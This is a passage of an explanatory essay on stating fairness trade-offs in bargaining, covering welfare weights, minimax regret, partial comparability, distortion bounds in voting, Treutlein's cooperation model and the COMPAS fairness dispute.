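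Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Several might be better for everyone than a clash but favour different agents, so the agents still face part of the original fairness trade-off.

Another problem is that an agent may demand more once failure becomes less harmful, much as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni's 2023 example has two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, with conflicting goals. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is a destructive fight. If they agree on a procedure that prevents such fights, Friendly can safely demand more, so Clippy prefers not to take part. The procedure would be better for both if their demands stayed the same, but Clippy has no reason to expect that.

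The CLR agenda therefore looks for conditions under which an agent won't respond to the other side's participation, actual or expected, by demanding more. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

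## Writing the trade-off down without resolving it

Ann and Ben may never agree on a fair division, but they can write down what they are choosing between and where they disagree. A complete statement of the trade-off has five parts, which the table gives for a single good when Ann's utility is *x* and Ben's is *k*(1 − *x*).

| Part of the statement | Ann and Ben's entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Every division of the good, with Ann's share *x* anywhere from 0 to 1 |
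| Estimated utilities, with ranges | *x* for Ann and *k*(1 − *x*) for Ben, with *k* between 0.8 and 1.25 |
| Disagreement point | Neither gets anything, which counts as zero for both |
| Rule | The largest sum of utilities |
| Welfare weights | 1 for each |

The range for *k* can record ignorance or disagreement. For example, Ann might think a unit of Ben's utility counts for 0.8 units of hers, while Ben thinks it counts for 1.25. They could equivalently enter the range in the last row, as a welfare weight on Ben's utility. As we have seen, an oracle couldn't narrow the range.

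The statement shows how much *k* matters under each rule. The Nash rule gives the same division at every value of *k*, so if Ann and Ben have agreed on it, they don't need to settle *k*. Under the equal-gains rule, Ann's share lies between 0.444 and 0.556, so they are arguing over a ninth of the good, and an even split is at most 0.056 away from the right answer. Under the sum rule, one of them gets the whole good, and which one depends on whether *k* is above or below 1.

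### Reading the weights off an outcome

An arbitrator who splits the good equally implicitly compares the agents' utilities, even if she says she hasn't. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that every Pareto-optimal compromise maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities, so we can work out which weights would have led to a given compromise.

This requires the set of feasible utilities to be convex, as it is when the agents can use lotteries. Through any point on the frontier, we can then draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the ratio of the two weights. With these weights, all points on the line have the same weighted sum, and no feasible point has a higher one.

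Suppose Ben's utility is √(1 − *x*). If Ann gets slightly more, he loses 1/(2√(1 − *x*)) units for each unit she gains, which is 0.71 at an equal split. If the arbitrator thinks the equal split is best, she must treat 0.71 of Ben's units as equal to one of Ann's, so each of Ben's units counts for 1.41 of Ann's. The table gives the implied weight for this and three other divisions.

| Division | Ann's share | Weight on Ben's utility if Ann's is 1 |
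|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Nash | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Ann can now ask why one unit of Ben's utility should count as much as 1.41 units of hers. The arbitrator might answer that Ben is poorer, or that the scale understates what he gains. Ann can also compare the weight with the one implied by the arbitrator's last decision about them. But the weight still depends on the scale chosen for Ben's utility.

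An outcome at a corner of the frontier reveals less, because many weights fit it. In an earlier example, Ann and Ben could choose a compromise worth 0.75 to each, or give either of them 1 and the other 0. The compromise maximises the weighted sum whenever the weight on Ben's utility is between 1/3 and 3 times the weight on Ann's. On a straight frontier, such as the one for utilities *x* and 1 − *x*, every division maximises the sum with equal weights, so we can't infer from the weights which division someone chose. And if lotteries are impossible, a compromise worth 0.4 to each may lie on the frontier even though it doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any weights.

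#### Choosing the weights first

One can also work in the other direction, choosing weights first and accepting the outcome they select. An example from Treutlein shows the danger. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's projects. Alice's utility is the total amount spent on her projects. Bob's projects have diminishing returns, so he gains √(2*s*) when one person spends *s* on them, and his utility is the sum of the gains from each person's spending. If they don't cooperate, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

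The first unit Alice spends on Bob's projects would do more for him than the last unit he spends himself, so both can gain from a trade. On the frontier, they spend equal amounts on his projects. If each spends 1.25, Bob is as well off as before and Alice gets 12.5. If each spends 2.5, Alice is as well off as before and Bob gets 4.47. Both gain from any amount in between, which corresponds to a weight on Bob's utility between 1.58 and 2.24.

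If they add up the utilities as written, the weight is 1. Each then spends only 0.5 on Bob's projects, which gives Alice 14 and Bob 2. Bob would have done better on his own. Treutlein therefore argues against letting a method of scaling utilities choose the compromise, since it may leave someone worse off than without a deal. He prefers to pick the outcome with a bargaining rule and derive the weights from that outcome. The Nash rule gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84, which implies a weight of 1.92.

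### Choosing with a range instead of a number

If Ann and Ben want the largest sum but can't agree on *k*, they can look for a division that won't be too bad for any *k* in the range. For each division and each value of *k*, they first calculate the loss, or regret, which is the largest total they could have had minus the total they get. If *k* is below 1, giving Ann everything would have been best, and the loss is (1 − *k*)(1 − *x*). If *k* is above 1, giving Ben everything would have been best, and the loss is (*k* − 1)*x*. The largest losses therefore occur at the ends of the range.

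| Ann's share | Loss if *k* = 0.8 | Loss if *k* = 1.25 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The worst loss is smallest where the two losses are equal, so 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.25*x* and *x* is about 0.444. This method, which economists call minimax regret, replaces an all-or-nothing recommendation with a moderate one without narrowing the range.

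But it also requires them to choose whose units to measure losses in. The losses in the table are in Ann's. If they use Ben's instead, dividing each loss by *k*, the best share for Ann is 0.556. They can avoid favouring either side by using the ratio of the total they get to the largest total available. An equal split makes the worst ratio as high as possible, securing at least 90% of the largest total for every *k* in the range. With no limits on *k*, it would still secure at least half.

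Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how likely each value of *k* is. If Ann and Ben could agree on probabilities, they might maximise the expected total. This total depends only on the average value of *k*, so they would again give one person everything unless the average was exactly 1. A moderate division under the sum rule therefore reflects caution about being wrong, and someone who doesn't share that caution has no reason to accept it.

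### Rankings with gaps

Ann and Ben could instead accept only the conclusions that hold for every *k* in the range. Amartya Sen proposed this approach, known as partial comparability, in 1970, as Pivato (2010) recounts in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Sen thought that precise comparisons between people might be impossible but that some rough ones were obvious. For example, when Rome burned, Nero's gain surely didn't outweigh the losses of all the other Romans. In Sen's model, the welfare weights may lie anywhere in a given set, and one outcome ranks above another only if its weighted sum is higher for all weights in the set.

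The table applies it to three holiday plans. Ben's utilities are on his own scale, before multiplying by *k*.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Total if *k* = 0.8 | Total if *k* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Hiking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Cycling | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

The totals change linearly with *k*, so checking the two ends of its range is enough. Hiking and cycling both beat sailing at each end, so Ann and Ben can rule out sailing, although Ann likes it best. Hiking and cycling remain unranked because each wins at one end. In general, a change that benefits Ben at Ann's expense is an improvement if he gains more than 1.25 of his units for each unit she loses, and makes things worse if he gains less than 0.8. If his gain falls between those limits, the change can't be ranked as better or worse.

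The ranking can order more pairs of plans than the Pareto standard, which can't compare any of the three, but fewer than a sum with fixed weights. How much it helps depends on the options. When Ann and Ben divide a single good, it can't rank any two divisions, because any transfer between them is an improvement at one end of the range and a loss at the other.

Pivato asks where such rough comparisons come from. His model starts with a person's physical state, such as their health and wealth, and their psychological state, such as their beliefs and desires, rather than with a utility function. It ranks combinations of the two states by well-being but leaves some pairs of combinations unranked. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. If both live in similar comfort, there may be no answer to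 which of them is better off.

Pivato's main evidence that people can compare different minds is that they already compare their own states of mind at different times. Someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than as a teenager is making such a comparison. So is someone deciding whether to have therapy or get an education, because either may change what they want. Pivato suggests extending these comparisons step by step from similar minds to less similar ones. When a change would alter a person's preferences, he argues that we should judge it by comparing the person's well-being before and after, rather than by the old or new preferences.

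This works better for people than for the tariff negotiators, who have no well-being of their own. Even for people, it won't distinguish a *k* of 0.9 from one of 1.1. But Pivato points out that many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to move money from the very rich to the very poor, don't need that much precision.

### What rankings alone can secure

Ann and Ben might know even less than a range for *k*. Suppose each can only rank the options. A rule that uses rankings may miss the option with the largest total utility, and researchers measure how badly it can miss with a ratio called distortion. For a given rule, it is the largest possible value of

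best attainable total / total under the rule,

taken over all utilities that fit the rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options, *a* and *b*. Half of the agents prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so the rankings favor neither. Suppose the rule picks *a*. The agents who prefer *a* may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The average utility is then 1/4 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, a ratio of 3. A coin toss would have given 1/2 on average, a ratio of 1.5.

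The example assumes that each agent's utilities add up to 1. Most research on rankings does the same, which amounts to fixing the welfare weights by convention. Even so, the guarantees get much worse as the number of options grows. If a vote among *m* options picks the one that the most agents rank first, at least 1/*m* of the agents rank it first, and each of them must value it at 1/*m* or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most *m*². Researchers have proved that no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With randomness, the best possible distortion grows only as fast as √*m*.

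These formulas leave out the constants, so they are of little use for short lists of options. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives actual values for two to five options under scoring rules, which give an option points based on its place in each ranking. A fixed scoring rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomised one picks each option with a probability proportional to its points.

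| Options | Best fixed scoring rule | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower limit for any randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.50 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

With five options, the best randomised rule secures at least 40% of the best total on average, while the best fixed rule secures only 9%. The figures for fixed rules come from a search over a fine grid, so a slightly better rule may exist. These ratios describe the worst case, in which each agent values its top few options equally and the rest at nothing. The rules may do better on real rankings. Ebadian and colleagues also show how to calculate the best lottery for a particular set of rankings and the guarantee it provides.

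The guarantees are stronger if the utilities have more structure. In one common model, agents and options are points in a space, such as positions on a political map, and an agent's disutility is its distance from the chosen option. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) recounts how researchers found rules with a distortion of 5, then 4.236, and finally 3, the best possible for a rule without randomness. The guarantee of 3 holds for any number of options. But the model assumes that a given distance is equally bad for every agent, so it builds in a comparison between agents.

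Without such a comparison, there may be no guarantee. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) studies rules that rank options for agents who care about the result to different degrees. Suppose two agents disagree about which of two options should come first, and the result matters *w* times as much to the second agent as to the first. A rule that isn't given *w* may rank the options as the first agent prefers, and the total loss can then be *w* times the minimum. Since *w* could be any number, the distortion has no limit unless the rule is given the weights or they lie in a restricted set. Writing down even a rough range for *k* provides such a restriction.

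### What a few questions add

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) proposed asking each agent to rank the options and answer a few questions about its utilities. For example, an agent might say how much an option is worth to it, or whether one option is at least *x* times better than another.

Asking two people one question each can guarantee them at least half of the best possible total value, however many options there are. Suppose Ann and Ben each state how much their favourite option is worth to them, and they choose the favourite of whoever gives the higher figure. No option can be worth more to the two of them together than the sum of their figures, and the chosen option is worth at least the higher figure, which is at least half of that sum.

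Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, found how the guarantee improves with more questions in larger groups. In their example, a manager assigns offices to doctors. Each doctor ranks the offices and states what their favourite is worth. The doctors then choose offices in order of their answers, highest first, and several may choose the same one. The manager asks each doctor what their chosen office is worth, then repeats the process with fewer places per office. Each answer also sets a minimum value for every office the doctor ranks higher. The manager picks the assignment with the highest total of these minimum values.

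With *n* doctors and *q* questions each, the distortion is at most *q* × *n*^(1/*q*). For 100 doctors, this bound is 100 with one question, 20 with two and 14 with three. For any fixed number of questions, no deterministic method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ebadian and Shah prove a similar result for choosing a single option, where the distortion depends on the number of agents or the number of options, whichever is smaller.

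The number of questions needed to limit distortion depends on the problem. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) studies how to pair agents from two groups so that no two would rather leave their partners for each other. One question per agent brings the distortion down to 2, but getting much closer to 1 takes many more. In *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences*, Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos (2025) study how to elect a committee of three or more from candidates on a line. They found that the distortion has no limit if the number of questions is at least three below the number of seats, but stays below a constant with somewhat more questions.

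All these methods assume accurate answers. Ebadian and Shah also place no restrictions on the utilities, so the doctors must answer in a unit that means the same for all of them. A doctor who wants a better office has an incentive to give a high number.

#### When the answers may be wrong

In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) ask how much a rule should rely on utility estimates that may be wrong. They compare the rule's distortion when the estimates are accurate with its distortion in the worst case.

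Suppose there are five options, and a quarter of the agents rank each of the first four first. All of them rank the fifth option second. According to the estimates, each agent values its top two options at 1/2 and the rest at nothing. The fifth option then has an average utility of 1/2, compared with 1/8 for each of the others. It is the right choice if the estimates are accurate, but it is worth nothing to anyone if the agents actually value only their favourites. A rule that guards against the second case must choose one of the first four, and so gets only a quarter of the best total utility when the estimates are accurate.

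Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that any fixed rule faces such a trade-off. It can keep the distortion near *m*² whether or not the estimates are accurate, or it can bring the distortion down to about *m* when they are accurate and let it rise to about *m*³ when they aren't. A simple compromise is to toss a coin to choose between the option that looks best on the estimates and the one that a good ranking rule picks. On average, the agents then get at least half of what the better-suited method would have given them.

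### A full statement under uncertainty about values

Treutlein's model also covers agents who don't know whose values they are dealing with. It concerns cooperation with distant agents who reason much as we do but have other goals, and who may exist if the universe is very large. If we decide to give some weight to their goals, this is evidence that agents who reason similarly are giving some weight to ours, so everyone may gain. Since the agents can't communicate, each has to work out the compromise alone.

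In the model, each agent has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances. All agents start with the same probabilities for the types and update them when they learn their own type. Treutlein mostly assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every agent. When there are many agents, an agent's own contribution to its utility hardly matters. A compromise then benefits the agent if the expected gains from agents of other types outweigh the expected losses from agents of its own type, who now do less for the values they share with it.

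Suppose there are two types, and each agent expects three quarters of the others to share its type. If an agent loses one unit from the compromise for every agent of its own type, it must gain at least three units for every agent of the other type to avoid an expected loss. If it expected half of the others to share its type, one unit would be enough.

The gains can shrink quickly as each type becomes less confident that the other exists. Suppose spending on a goal produces utility equal to the square root of the amount spent. If each type expects half of the others to be of the other type, each agent spends half its resources on the other's goal, and everyone's expected utility rises by 41%. If each type expects only a quarter, each agent spends a tenth on the other's goal, and the rise is about 5%. The gain is smaller because each type expects fewer agents of the other type, and each of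 those agents gives less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

In Treutlein's model, all cooperating agents must maximise the same weighted sum to reach the Pareto frontier, so they can't each choose their own weights. Treutlein suggests using the Nash rule to find the compromise because it follows from plausible conditions, so similar agents might also arrive at it without communicating. He also proves that any outcome better for everyone than ordinary self-interested play can be an equilibrium, meaning that each agent's action is best given what it implies about the others' actions. This shows that compromise can be rational, but it gives no reason to choose one compromise over another.

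It remains unclear what the disagreement point should be when nobody negotiates. Treutlein considers two candidates, self-interested play and a "threat point" at which agents choose their fallback actions to get a better deal. With the threat point, the Nash rule can leave an agent worse off than in a self-interested equilibrium.

Some of the agents may also do better by leaving the full compromise and making their own. Whether any compromise prevents this depends on how the remaining agents would respond. Treutlein proves that such a compromise always exists if utilities are sums of separate contributions from each agent and the departing group expects the remaining agents to choose whichever of their efficient options is worst for the group. If the remaining agents would instead return to self-interested play, such a compromise may not exist.

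He also says future work should relax the assumption of shared starting probabilities. Although the agents are unsure which types exist, the model gives each type an exact utility function. Agents whose own utilities are uncertain, like the students in Murcia, would also need a range of utilities within each type.

### Objections to formal statements

A weight of 1.41 looks like a measurement, so a reader may forget that it depends on a guess about Ben's attitude to gambles and on an arbitrary choice of units. Stating a range helps, but its ends can look just as precise. If Ann and Ben lowered the bottom of the range for *k* from 0.8 to 0.6, minimax regret would give Ann 0.615 of the good instead of 0.444. They should try several ranges and report which conclusions hold across them. Hiking would still beat sailing if *k* could be as low as 0.7, but not if it could be 0.6.

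They can exploit the same sensitivity. Ben can gain by exaggerating the uncertainty about *k*, even if nobody's best guess changes. If he persuades Ann that *k* could be as high as 1.5, his share under minimax regret rises from 0.556 to 0.714. With only a vague appeal to fairness, he has no range to exaggerate, although he can still try to influence the arbitrator in other ways. With a written range, Ann at least knows which claim to check.

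They could also agree on the range before they know which end favours whom, or use a rule that gives no reward for lying. Ebadian and colleagues note that randomised scoring rules give no such reward, so with up to five options the agents can remove the incentive to lie and keep the distortion below 2.5. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, in several voting problems, the best randomised rules that reward honesty use only rankings and do almost as well as the best ranking rules of any kind. With a randomised rule, the agents have to accept a lottery, and the guarantee covers only the sum of utilities on an agreed scale.

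A deeper objection is that stating a trade-off formally does not settle the moral choice. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) discusses the well-known case of COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had given Black defendants higher scores than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

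Both claims can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and in each group 20% of those with a low score and 80% of those with a high score are arrested again. A score then means the same thing in both groups. But if 50 people in the first group have the high score and only 20 in the second do, the average predicted risk among those who are not arrested again is 32% in the first group and 24% in the second. Raghavan and his co-authors proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same overall rate of rearrest.

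The proof showed that the two sides were arguing about standards rather than data, and that no better program could satisfy both, though it didn't show which standard was right. If one of Ann and Ben wants the Nash rule and the other wants equal gains, their statement can show them the same about their disagreement.

Raghavan also warns that any formal measure of fairness is incomplete. He suggests using such measures to detect clear cases of unfairness, not to certify a decision as fair. Partial rankings suit this purpose because we can use them to rule out the sailing plan without claiming that either of the other plans is fair. He also cites a worry that attention to formulas may obscure broader ethical problems, since making a wrongful act slightly fairer doesn't make it right. For example, a division calculated from Ben's threat to destroy something of Ann's could be unfair even if the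 calculation is exact.
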